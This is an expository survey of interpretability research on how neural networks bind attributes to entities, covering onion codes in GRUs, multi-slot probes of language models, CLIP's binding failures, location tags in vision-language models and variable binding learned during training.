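Even when a code combines fillers and roles systematically, a linear probe may not be able to read it. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), a common type of recurrent network, to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens, drawn from a set of 30. In the smallest networks, they found that a token had the same direction at every position and that its *magnitude* indicated its position in the sequence. They had expected each position to have its own set of directions.

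In a simplified version with two tokens, let a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and multiply the first token by 1, the second by 0.4 and the third by 0.16. The sequence a, b, b becomes

a + 0.4b + 0.16b = (1, 0.56).

The larger coordinate shows that a came first. Subtracting a leaves (0, 0.56), so b came second. Subtracting 0.4b then leaves (0, 0.16), so b also came third. Csordás and colleagues call this an *onion representation*, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. The network can do this because each token it produces becomes its next input, and that token determines what to subtract.

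No linear probe can read the second token from this code. The two coordinates always add up to 1.56, so the first coordinate contains all the information.

| Sequence | aaa | aab | aba | abb | baa | bab | bba | bbb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First coordinate | 1.56 | 1.40 | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Second token | a | a | b | b | a | a | b | b |

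As the coordinate decreases, the second token changes from a to b, back to a, and then to b again. A linear probe has only one decision boundary, so it can't separate a from b along this coordinate.

To test for this code in real networks, Csordás and colleagues learned a vector E for each token and a scale for each position j, and replaced one token with another by

h′ = h + sⱼ ⊙ (E(new) − E(old)), with sⱼ = gγʲ + βj + b.

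The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-wise multiplication, so each coordinate can have its own scale. They compared this with swapping a learned set of directions for each position, or for each pair of neighbouring tokens. The table shows how often the network then produced the intended sequence.

| Size of the network's vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
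| Directions for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Directions for neighbouring pairs | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

In the two smallest networks, only the onion edit works. It also works in the largest ones, which have separate directions for each position. Csordás and colleagues think the edit's adjustable scales are flexible enough to imitate that code, so its success alone doesn't show that a network uses an onion code. Probes gave further evidence for an onion code at size 64, where a linear probe recovered 1 percent of the sequences and a small nonlinear network 4 percent, while a probe that peeled off one token at a time recovered 97 percent.

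How the network produced its output also mattered. A linear probe recovered 89 percent of the sequences when networks of the same size did not receive their own output as input. An onion code is poorly suited to answering questions about arbitrary entities, because a network can reach an inner layer only through the outer ones. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, but they suggest that the need to fit many features into a limited residual stream could favour onion codes there.

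As they argue, the onion is a counterexample to the view that networks encode everything as directions. It is also a sum over pairs, in which the vector for "b in second place" is b multiplied by the scale for second place. In the simplified version, this sum is a tensor product whose role vectors have a single coordinate. Three such roles can't be linearly independent, so no fixed query can unbind one of them exactly. In a real GRU, the scales differ between coordinates, so each position has its own diagonal matrix, and the fit can reproduce any set of matrices.

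Zhang and McCoy reply along these lines, arguing that tensor products can capture structures like the onion and citing their own recurrent networks. In a GRU that reversed lists, a trained linear probe identified the first number only 58.7 percent of the time, yet when the decoder was given vectors from the tensor-product fit, it produced the right output 99.96 percent of the time. However, their networks used vectors of size 256, and at that size Csordás and colleagues could already edit tokens using directions for neighbouring pairs. The GRUs that McCoy and colleagues fitted are a closer match, at size 64, but nobody has checked whether they used an onion code.

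## Can one token hold the attributes of two entities?

Tensor-product fits suggest that the activation at one token can hold several pairs, but they don't show which pairs the model uses later. In April 2026, researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program studied both questions using lists of fictional characters. They found that a model's activations at the tokens about one character also hold the previous character's trait, along separate directions. The model used this second trait to compare neighbours in the list, but not to answer simple questions about who has the trait.

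### A probe with several slots

The researchers gave Qwen3-32B, an open model, 10,000 prompts that each described eight characters. Each character had one of 15 traits, which the descriptions conveyed indirectly, for example by saying that the character dissects conversations hours after they end. The researchers recorded the layer 45 activations at the four full stops in each description.

The *multi-slot probe* looks for information about several characters in one activation. It uses a few linear classifiers, called *slots*, that are shared across all the characters. A router learns which slot to use for each combination of token and character. At a full stop in Bob's description, for example, the router might use one slot to predict Bob's trait and another to predict Alice's. Training a separate probe for every combination would show what can be read from the activation, but not whether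 the model reuses the same directions for different characters.

With two or more slots, the router uses one to read the trait of the character the text is currently describing and another to read the trait of the previous character. When the text moves from Alice to Bob, Alice's trait therefore moves from the *current-entity slot* to the *prior-entity slot*. The table shows the probe's accuracy over all characters and tokens.

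| Model | 1 slot | 2 slots | 3 slots | 4 slots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.7% | 44.1% | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.7% | 47.0% | 54.2% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 29.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | 51.0% |

These figures look low because most of the predictions concern characters from further back. Eight descriptions give 36 pairs of a description and a character mentioned so far. The character is the current one in 8 pairs, the previous one in 7, and an earlier one in 21. A probe that always got the current character right and guessed among 15 traits for the rest would score about 27 percent. If it also always got the previous character right, it would score about 46 percent. The measured scores are close to these, although some of the accuracy comes from the first character in the list, whose trait remains partly readable throughout. A third slot mainly captures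 that character.

### Why two slots avoid the swap problem

For example, slots preserve the pairing of colours with shapes in an activation with four coordinates: current red, current blue, previous red and previous blue. After "The square is red. The circle is blue.", the activation is (0, 1, 1, 0). After "The square is blue. The circle is red.", it is (1, 0, 0, 1). Each activation is a plain sum of two vectors, and a linear probe can read the colour of either shape.

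This is a sum over pairs, with "current" and "previous" as the roles. It works where adding a tag to each colour would fail, because each slot uses a different direction for the same colour, just as matrix binding uses a different matrix for each role.

But the roles describe recency, not particular entities, so if the order of the shapes varies, no single direction represents "the square is red."

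### Is one slot a rotated copy of the other?

The classifiers' weights for the two slots had a correlation of only 0.11, so the directions for "current character is brave" and "previous character is brave" have little in common. The model could still be using one fixed rotation to turn every current-entity vector into its prior-entity counterpart. Such a rotation could make the two directions for each trait nearly perpendicular while keeping the relations among traits the same.

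If a rotation turned each trait's vector in one slot into its vector in the other, any two traits would be equally similar in both slots, because rotations preserve cosines. For example, suppose the current-entity vectors for "tall" and "strong" are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6. Rotating them by 90 degrees gives (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), whose cosine is also 0.6. The researchers compared the similarities among all the traits in the two slots and found a correlation of 0.34, where an exact rotation would give 1.

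A general linear map doesn't have to preserve cosines. If a map triples the second coordinate of the original vectors, they become (1, 0) and (0.6, 2.4), and their cosine falls to 0.24. So the low correlation doesn't rule out that the model applies some other matrix to every trait. Finding such a matrix for these 15 traits would be weak evidence unless it also worked for traits withheld from the fit, as in the tests of tensor products.

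Even the evidence against a rotation is indirect, because a classifier's weights need not match the directions in which the model writes a trait. Training the classifier also tilts its weights away from other information that varies in the activation, and this tilt may differ between the slots. Noise in the weights would lower the correlation too.

A related result from a larger model looks more like a rotation. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dialogues in which each of two speakers had a randomly chosen emotion. The directions for the current speaker's emotion were nearly perpendicular to those for the other speaker's. Yet the similarities among the 171 emotions were highly consistent between the two sets of directions, unlike the similarities among traits in Qwen3-32B.

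The directions in Claude were also relative to the current speaker. The model represented a human's emotion during the human's turn much as it represented the assistant's emotion during the assistant's turn, and replacing the two with generic characters made little difference. However, the directions for the other speaker also seem to include how the current speaker might react, as Sofroniew and colleagues note, so a direction that predicts another person's emotion may not represent that emotion alone.

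### What the model uses the prior-entity slot for

To find out whether the model uses the information, the Fellows Program researchers switched to short lists of six characters, each with a one-word trait. In the example below, tall Alice is followed by cool Bob, funny Carol and brave David.

The researchers changed the information about a character in either that character's own tokens or the next character's tokens. The table shows the effects of changing it in the next character's tokens.

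| Question | Does changing the prior-entity information affect the answer? |
| --- | --- |
| Who came after Alice? | Yes |
| Do any neighbouring characters have opposite traits? | Yes |
| Is anyone in the list tall? | Almost not at all |
| What is the tall character's name? | No |

For the question about who came after Alice, they made a second list that swapped Alice and Carol, along with their traits, which changes the right answer from Bob to David. The sentences about Bob and David are identical and in the same positions in both lists, so any difference in their activations must come from the earlier text. Copying the activations for these two sentences from the second list into the first made the model favour David. Copying only the keys had a larger effect than copying only the values. This is expected if the model searches for a token marked "the previous character is Alice" and then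 reads the name there.

Patching would not have worked for the question about opposite traits, because an activation at "cool" taken from a text in which the previous character was uncool might already encode that the two traits conflict. The researchers instead used 1,000 random lists to average the activations at trait words separately for each trait of the previous character. At "Bob is cool", they then added the vector for "the previous character is uncool" and subtracted the vector for "the previous character is tall", both scaled to a tenth of their size.

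This made the model more likely to report a conflict, and the opposite change made it less likely. The effect appeared only when they changed the input to the layers' *MLPs*, which process each token's vector separately, and not when they changed the keys and values. The comparison therefore seems to happen at Bob's token, where both traits are available.

That comparison can't be linear. Being cool conflicts with a previous character who is uncool, and being uncool conflicts with one who is cool, but matching attributes don't conflict. As with the earlier code for which shape and which colour came first, no weighted sum separates the conflicts from the matches. An MLP can separate them because it is nonlinear.

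The model didn't use the prior-entity slot for the two remaining questions, although they are simpler. To test "Is anyone tall?", the researchers used a list in which Alice was funny and nobody was tall. Copying Alice's activations from a list in which she was tall made the model favour "yes". Bob's activations from that list should contain "the previous character is tall", but copying them had almost no effect. To test the question about the tall character's name, the researchers exchanged Alice's and Carol's traits. Copying the activations for Alice and Carol moved the answer towards Carol, while copying those for Bob and David had no effect.

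The result for "Is anyone tall?" is more informative than the result for the test about names. In the names test, Alice's own tokens still marked her as tall after the patch to Bob and David, so the model had a direct source that could outweigh an indirect one. For "Is anyone tall?", a single sign of a tall character should have been enough for a yes, and the only evidence against it in the list was the absence of other signs. Neither test shows what the model would do if it could not attend to Alice's own tokens.

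There is also a small gap between the two halves of the study, because the probes learned from descriptions several sentences long and these experiments used short lists. The steering experiment shows that the model can react to a previous character's trait in such lists, but it doesn't show how accurately a probe could read that trait from Bob's unaltered tokens.

### Two subjects and one object

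A list lets the model read about one character at a time. The researchers also wrote sentences that make it harder to keep the bindings at separate tokens:

*Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks.*

The model then had to complete a sentence such as "Alice is the one who prepares". The object has not appeared yet when the model reads "Alice prepares", so the natural place to record both facts about the food is the token "food".

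A sum over concepts would fail here because it would contain the same four concepts (Alice, Bob, prepares and consumes) at both "food" and "drinks". A sum over pairs of concepts would differ between the two tokens.

There were 100 variations of the sentences, each with four questions. The researchers compared them with two control versions:

- In the separated version, each fact has its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food."
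- In the flipped version, the object comes first: "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob." The model can now record one fact at "Alice" and the other at "Bob".

Guessing between the two objects gives 50 percent, but even 75 percent doesn't require two bindings at one token. Suppose the model records only the nearer subject and verb, so that "food" holds "Bob consumes" and "drinks" holds "Alice consumes". It then answers both questions about consuming correctly and guesses on both questions about preparing, which gives

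½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%.

Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance. Four much larger open models, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, also made regular mistakes. Most models were nearly perfect on the separated version and did much better on the flipped version than on the original. Like the original, the flipped version has two subjects and one object in each sentence, so the number of facts per sentence can't explain the errors on the original.

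Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two closed models that were recent at the time of the study, succeeded most consistently. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, within a week of Google's release of Gemini 3 (Willison, 2025). The stronger model in a family always did better. For example, Opus 4.5 beat Sonnet 4.5, and Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These successes don't establish that the newer models hold two bindings in one activation. The researchers suggest three possibilities:

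- The model has a vector for each combination, such as "Alice prepares", and adds both vectors at "food".
- It puts "Alice" and "prepares" in one slot and "Bob" and "consumes" in another.
- It spreads the facts over neighbouring tokens, for example by recording one at "food" and the other at the full stop.

A two-step lookup would also work. The model could first find the "prepares" that follows "Alice", retrieve the order index of its sentence, and then look for the object with the same index. "Food" would then need only the label "first sentence", and no information about who does what. Telling these mechanisms apart requires access to the activations, which outside researchers don't have for closed models.

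All the models had to answer immediately. A model that can write out its reasoning could first restate the sentence as two separate facts, which would turn the hard version into the easy one.

### Readable, bound and used

A probe can read information from the prior-entity slot that the model uses for some purposes but not others. Other experiments show that an attribute a probe can read may not even be bound to the right entity.

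*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studied texts that give one object two colours, such as a cup that is blue in reality but green in a painting, and then mention the object again. In Qwen2.5-3B, linear probes on the activation at the last "cup" identified the real colour with 96 percent accuracy and the painted colour with 94 percent (chance was 25 percent). One activation can therefore hold two values of the same attribute.

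They then added a second object with two colours of its own. At the token for the first object, probes read the second object's colours almost as well as the first's, with a gap of only 7 percentage points in Qwen and 9 in Pythia-2.8B. The gap disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler. So a probe that reads "blue" at "cup" may be detecting little more than that the text mentioned something blue. The multi-slot probe is less open to this objection because it has to use the same activation to assign different traits to the current and previous characters.

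Steele and colleagues also found that a model's report of a colour and its use of that colour can depend on different directions. They added a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna, while red and brown ones go to Ben. They then looked for directions along which they could replace part of the activation to change the reported colour. In Qwen, replacing that part changed the reported colour in every case but never changed who received the object. When they instead chose directions to change the recipient, the recipient changed every time, and the reported colour changed in 32 percent of cases.

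The separation was less clear in Falcon3-3B, where the directions for the reported colour also changed the recipient 49 percent of the time. The interventions in Qwen took place at layer 34 of 36, where directions that control the report may have more to do with producing the colour word than with storing the object's colour.

The same gap between what probes can read and what a network uses appears outside language. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examined networks that process nested brackets. Probes could read a bracket's nesting depth, which open bracket had to be closed next, and a measure of distance. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the bracket that had to be closed next made performance collapse.

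Ravulapalli and colleagues, who had found correct pairings in the activations behind wrong answers, also tried to use those pairings to correct the answers. Where the probe's answer differed from the model's, the researchers moved the activation at the end of the question away from the average for the model's answer and towards the average for the probe's. They did not give the probe the correct answers.

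Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 17 percentage points on average, and in Pythia-1.4B it rose from 32 to 75 percent. Random vectors of the same length corrected between 2 and 18 percent of the errors. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, however, moving towards the right answer corrected only 18 percent of the errors. The method also gives the model an answer that the probe has already extracted, so it doesn't show that the model's own lookup could have retrieved the stored pairing.

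Such gaps may exist because only some of a model's information is in a form it can report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a small set of directions in Claude models that are available for report and flexible reasoning, while much more of the processing is automatic. With these directions suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and made many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. If the prior-entity slot lies mostly outside these directions, that could explain why it supports comparisons between neighbours but not answers about who is tall. Measuring how much the slot overlaps with the directions in the same model would test this.

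## Do image-text models keep attributes with the right objects?

A language model can store the attributes of different entities at different tokens. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 to match images with captions, uses one vector for all the objects in an image and another for all the objects in a caption. An image encoder and a text encoder produce these vectors, which have the same number of dimensions, and CLIP scores the match by the cosine between them. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs.

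### A caption works like a linear probe

*Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) notes that the world contains far more objects and attributes than CLIP's vectors have dimensions. It also notes that these vectors all have length one, so the cosine between an image vector i and a caption vector t is their dot product, i · t. For a given caption, this product is a weighted sum of the image vector's coordinates, so each caption acts as a linear probe on the image. An experimenter would normally train a probe's weights, but here the text encoder supplies them.

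The match can therefore fail because the image vector does not contain the pairing of colours with shapes, or because it does but the caption supplies the wrong weights.

Suppose the text encoder simply adds word vectors, so that t(red square) = t(red) + t(square). Apart from small changes when CLIP rescales the vectors to length one, every image then satisfies

score(red square) + score(blue circle) = score(blue square) + score(red circle).

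The two true descriptions of a scene can't both score higher than the two false ones, however much the image vector contains.

### The first tests, in 2022

*Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (2022) tested CLIP on computer-generated images of cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. CLIP had to choose the correct label, such as "red cube", from five options. With one object in the image, it was right 92 percent of the time on the main test set. With two objects, such as a red cube and a yellow sphere, two of the four wrong labels swapped the colours ("yellow cube" and "red sphere"). CLIP's score on the same colour-shape combinations then fell to 31 percent.

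Guessing among the five labels would be right 20 percent of the time. A model that recognised every colour and shape but not how they were paired could usually rule out two of the four wrong labels, and guessing among the remaining three would be right 33 percent of the time. CLIP's score is close to 33 percent. It scored 27 percent on a second set of combinations and 7 percent on a third, which contained only two combinations.

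Training CLIP further on the two-object images raised its score on the training combinations to 87 percent but lowered its score on new ones to 0.25 percent, probably because it had learned to choose labels seen in training. Replacing the text encoder with one that added word vectors gave 21 percent on new combinations. Another replacement encoder scored 20 percent. It used Plate's circular convolution to combine "red" with the role of adjective and "cube" with the role of noun, then added the results. The label it produces is still a colour vector plus a shape vector, so the equation above applies to it too.

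In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested models on photographs. In each of 28,748 cases, a model had to choose between a correct caption, such as "the crouched cat and the open door", and a version with the attributes swapped. CLIP chose correctly 62 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50. Three other image-text models, Flava, X-VLM and BLIP, scored 73, 87 and 88 percent. Some of the swapped captions are implausible whatever the photograph shows, which may have helped the models.

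Yuksekgonul and colleagues trace the weakness to CLIP's training task, which is to pick the matching caption from a batch. A batch rarely contains two captions with the same words in a different order, so a model can usually find the match just by recognising the concepts. When they shuffled the words in every caption, most of the models they tested lost little accuracy at finding the right image or caption.

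### The pairing is in both vectors

These tests can't show which of the two failures occurs, because they always compare an image with a caption. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) examined the image and caption vectors separately in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. They used scenes with two objects, either coloured solids (the CLEVR dataset) or rendered animals (PUG:SPARE). For each object, such as a cube, they trained one linear probe to read its attribute from the image vector and another to read it from the caption vector.

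| Test | Coloured solids | Animals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP chooses between the right caption and a swapped one | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Linear probe on the image vector | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the caption vector | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CLIP chooses after a linear correction to the caption vector | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The probes chose among eight attributes, so random guessing would score 0.12. A fairer baseline is about 0.5, the score of a probe that identified the two colours present but not which one belongs to the cube. The probes score far above both.

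Koishigarina and colleagues also trained new encoders only to recognise which attributes were present. Probes on these encoders scored 0.66 for images and 0.85 for text, so an encoder can evidently keep part of the pairing between attributes and objects even when its training task doesn't require it.

In a harder test, the task was to tell whether an image of many green spheres and red cubes also contained a red sphere. A linear classifier on the image vector was right more than 80 percent of the time with up to 35 objects, while matching the image against captions did no better than guessing. However, accuracy at reading each object's colour from image vectors fell from about 90 percent with two objects to about 60 percent with many, while accuracy from caption vectors stayed above 80 percent.

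The last row of the table comes from replacing i · t with i · At, where A is a matrix with about 590,000 learned numbers. Koishigarina and colleagues trained A on correct and swapped captions, leaving both encoders unchanged. A small example shows how this can work. The first coordinate of each vector stands for the four concepts that every version of the scene shares. The image encoder records the pairing in the second coordinate (+1 if the square is red, −1 if it is blue), and the text encoder records it in the third.

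| | Vector | Score with the image (1, 1, 0) | After A moves the third coordinate to the second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red square and blue circle | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Blue square and red circle | (1, 0, −1) | 1 | 0 |

A linear probe can read the pairing from either the image vector or the caption vector, but the pairing doesn't affect their dot product because the two encoders encode it along different directions. CLIP's own vectors are somewhat like this. For the coloured solids, the cosine between the image probes' weights and the caption probes' weights was 0.20 before the correction and 0.75 after it.

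The correction helped less on photographs. It raised accuracy on Yuksekgonul and colleagues' attribute test from 63 to 69 percent, while a version of CLIP whose encoders were further trained on swapped captions reached 71 percent. The correction also made CLIP slightly worse at classifying images of single objects.

### Does CLIP compute a red square from "red" and "square"?

In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, the same group (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) estimated a vector for each object, such as "red cube", by averaging CLIP's vectors for all the two-object scenes with that object in a given position. Adding two of these object vectors accounted for 84 percent of the variation among images of animals and 92 percent among captions. CLIP's vector for a scene is therefore roughly the sum of the vectors for its attribute-object pairs.

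Each object vector is mostly a sum of its concept vectors. Concept vectors alone accounted for 71 percent of the variation among image vectors and 84 percent among caption vectors. The remainder distinguishes one pairing of concepts from another. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the concept vectors from the image vectors, scores for probes of single concepts fell from 0.94 to 0.05, but scores for probes of whole objects fell only from 0.96 to 0.85. Subtracting the object vectors reduced both scores to almost zero.

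They could also edit a scene's vector by subtracting one object's vector and adding another's. For the coloured solids, the result was closest to CLIP's vector for the intended scene in almost every case.

Uselis and colleagues examined whether CLIP computes the remainder from the colour and the shape by a general rule. They trained small networks to predict CLIP's vector from a list of the concepts in each object, then tested them on scenes made entirely of withheld combinations. Probes could read the right concepts from the predicted vectors more than 80 percent of the time once the networks had seen over 30 percent of the combinations. But the probes could identify the right objects in images at most 20 percent of the time.

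CLIP seems to have a largely separate remainder for each combination, much like the table of unrelated pair vectors that a flexible tensor-product fit can imitate. This would explain why the image and text encoders disagree, since two encoders that each store arbitrary remainders are unlikely to store the same ones. It also limits what we can conclude from the matrix A. Koishigarina and colleagues tested whether A recovers the pairing, but not whether it works for unseen colour-shape combinations, which the 2022 test required.

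A single vector doesn't have to work this way. Uselis and colleagues trained small pairs of encoders from scratch on artificial scenes, and some learned to match combinations that were absent from training. The formula that best predicted their vectors for two objects with colours c₁, c₂ and shapes s₁, s₂ was

h = u(c₁) + u(s₁) + u(c₂) + u(s₂) + v₁(c₁) ⊙ w₁(s₁) ⊙ v₂(c₂) ⊙ w₂(s₂).

The first four terms are a sum over concepts, and the product contains the pairing. Because the product multiplies the concepts of both objects together, this code is not a plain sum over pairs. A formula with a separate product for each object did better than addition alone but worse than this one, especially when there were many possible objects. Among about 500 trained models, the formula best fitted those that handled new combinations best. For CLIP, the same formula predicted the concepts but almost none of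 the objects.

### When the model keeps a vector for each part of the image

CLIP's image encoder divides a picture into patches, represents each patch as a vector, and then summarises the patches in a single vector. Huang and colleagues compared such summaries with the full set of patch vectors in several image models. The full set held nearly all of the information about which combinations were present. The summary vector held less than half, and most of that was readable only by a probe that multiplies coordinates. These are minimum figures, because an imperfect probe misses some of the information in a vector.

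Most newer image-text models pass the image encoder's patch vectors to a language model instead of a summary. A small network first converts the vectors to the language model's input format, and the language model then processes them like text tokens. It can therefore use the same methods for images as for text.

In the 2025 workshop paper *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi tested whether one such model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, uses binding IDs. An image showed a green sphere and a red cube, and the text said that the green object contained item P and the red object contained item I. When asked what the sphere contained, the model had to connect the sphere in the image to "P" in the text by its colour, which the question didn't mention.

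They estimated the difference between the two objects' tags by averaging, as Feng and Steinhardt had done for names and countries, and used different shapes, colours and items for the estimate. Swapping the tags at either the image patches or the items reduced accuracy from 1.00 to at most 0.05, but swapping them at both restored it to at least 0.95. Random vectors of the same length had no effect, nor did swapping the tags at the colour words. By the time the question comes, the item apparently carries a tag that matches the object directly.

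The tag may just encode location, because the objects always appeared at fixed places in the image. In models like this, the image usually comes before the text, so the tag on the sphere could not depend on which object the text mentions first.

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found more direct evidence that location serves as the tag. They gave Qwen2-VL-7B images with captions that described all but one of the objects. At the end of the caption, activations in layers 19 and 20 grouped by the location of the undescribed object, and those in layers 23 to 27 grouped by its colour and shape. Using patching, they identified one set of attention heads that select the location and a later set that retrieve the features found there.

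To test the retrieval step, Assouel and colleagues showed the model images of four objects and asked for the colour of one. They averaged the difference between the keys at two locations, then added it to one object's keys and subtracted it from the other's. In layers 21 to 28, this made the model report the other object's colour with an effectiveness of 93 to 99 percent. It was much less effective before layer 21.

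The location code comes mainly from the image encoder and extends well beyond the objects, according to *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*. In images with three squares in a row, linear probes trained on the squares' patches also assigned positions to the background, in strips that lined up with the squares. Swapping the whole strips for the left and right squares reliably changed answers about what was to the left or right, but swapping only the squares' own patches did not. This may be why Saravanan and colleagues got their best results when they also changed a margin of three patches around each object.

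The models still answered better than chance after the researchers removed the location code from the image encoder's output. The language model can build a replacement code in its middle layers, this time at the objects' own patches.

### Do overlapping neurons cause the errors?

In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) blame binding errors on neurons that respond to several features at once. They recorded 24,576 neurons in CLIP's image encoder while it processed 500 pictures of simple shapes. One neuron, for example, responded strongly to circles, squares and the colour pink. For every pair of features, they compared a measure of shared neurons with how well CLIP's output separated the two features. Pairs that scored higher on this measure were somewhat harder to separate, though the researchers call the correlation weak.

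The study gives little reason to think that such neurons cause misbinding. It counts an error when CLIP's vector for one feature lies closer to the average for another, as when a square is mistaken for a circle. These errors confuse one feature with another, whereas misbinding attaches a correctly recognised feature to the wrong object. The measure of shared neurons also adds up how strongly a neuron prefers each of the two features, so a neuron that responds only to circles raises the score for "circle and square" as much as one that responds equally to both. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues did not change any neuron to see whether the errors changed.

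The swaps in LLaVA and Qwen2-VL are much stronger evidence, because they make the model give the specific wrong answer predicted in advance. But they only show how the models succeed in simple scenes. Explaining the models' errors requires intervening on scenes they get wrong.

Assouel and colleagues used grids of 9 or 16 objects. In the easier version, most objects had different colours and shapes. In the harder version, the same few colours and shapes recurred in every combination, and the location code was weaker. For the harder images, they replaced the layer 18 activation at the end of the caption with the average activation for the same missing location in the easier version.

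| Grid | Few shared features | Many shared features | Many shared features, activation replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 3 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 4 × 4 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy. The researchers chose the average according to the right location, so the replacement also gave the model that location. The remaining errors probably arise later, when the model retrieves the features.

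*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* reports a similar repair on ordinary photographs, for questions about whether one thing is left of, right of, above or below another. Strengthening the location directions at every image token corrected 54 percent of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors and 40 percent of Gemma-3-4B's. Strengthening random directions corrected 13 and 10 percent. The researchers chose the strength separately for each question, which inflates both sets of figures, but the gains persisted when they chose it using other images.

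### Crowded scenes in 2026

Small models now handle scenes with few objects well. The three Qwen models in that study, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, scored at least 96 percent on artificial images of three objects. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 73 percent on composites of photographs, and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B scored 88 percent.

Image-text models still mix up parts of different objects in crowded scenes. Huang and colleagues cite a model that was asked to describe one cell of a grid puzzle and answered "a triangle with an X inside", combining parts of two neighbouring cells. Such errors became much rarer when each cell was presented as a separate image.

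In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a version of Treisman and Gelade's search task. Each image showed 50 coloured letters, and the model had to answer a question such as whether there was a blue H. It attended mainly to wrong letters that shared the target's colour or shape. In images of single letters, its vectors for two letters were more alike when the letters shared a feature. Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that shared features cause the model's errors by drawing attention to the wrong objects. The attention pattern fits that explanation, but they did not redirect attention in this task to see whether the errors disappeared.

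One experiment compared two ways of training the model to find a target, such as a blue H, in an image. One version answered immediately, while the other first listed each object's coordinates, shape and colour. Both became nearly perfect on images with one target. On images with several targets, which should be easier, only the version that listed the objects stayed accurate. The other version had evidently learned some regularity of the training images instead of how to find the target.

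Molmo-7B's developers had already trained it to point at objects. As the model wrote the objects' coordinates, its attention moved from one object to the next. When Haputhanthri and colleagues replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for a later object, the model wrote the later object's coordinates and continued from there, skipping the objects in between. Attention in this model therefore selects objects one at a time, much as Treisman and Gelade proposed that human attention does.

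However, the list in the search task not only directs attention but also lets the model read the answer from its own text, such as "shape: H, colour: blue". The largest model in these training experiments had 12 billion parameters, so the results don't show how often the much stronger models of late 2026 misbind when they answer immediately.

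## When does binding appear in training, and what does further training change?

Feng and Steinhardt found tags in every sufficiently large model from two families, but we can't learn from finished models which part of training produced the tags, or whether different data would have led to a different mechanism. Researchers have therefore trained small networks from scratch on binding tasks and compared large models before and after further training.

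### From guessing to looking up

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer with 38 million parameters on 450,000 short programs. Each program has 16 lines that set a variable equal to a digit or to another variable, and a final line that asks for one variable's value. A shortened program might set b = 8, q = b and z = q, then ask for z. Finding the answer, 8, takes three steps. The real programs require one to four steps and contain other chains that lead to wrong digits.

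The network learned in three phases.

| Training steps | Accuracy | How the network answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 800 | about 12% | With a digit, almost at random |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | Often with the digit from the first or second line |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | 99%, later above 99.9% | By following the chain |

The guess in the second phase works because Wu and colleagues' generator is biased towards long chains, which tend to start near the top of the program. Accuracy in this phase was over 90 percent when the answer was on the first line and about 65 percent when it was on the second. In early experiments with easier programs, networks solved the whole task with shortcuts and never learned to follow the chains. With the harder programs, all six training runs went through the same three phases.

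To trace the final method, Wu and colleagues changed the digit at the start of a chain and patched activations from the changed program into the original run. The digit's influence moved along the chain, from the end of one line to the end of the next, mostly between layers 6 and 9. At the end of each line, they also found 10 directions for the digit and 26 for the name of the variable that the line defines. Swapping the part of the activation along the digit directions had the intended effect in 92 percent of cases, compared with 87 percent for the name directions.

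This is how the residual stream can serve as *addressable memory*, in which a program finds a value by its address. The results fit this picture of the shortened program:

| Line | Name at the end of the line (address) | Digit at the end of the line (content) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| b = 8 | b | 8 |
| q = b | q | 8, copied from the line with address b |
| z = q | z | 8, copied from the line with address q |

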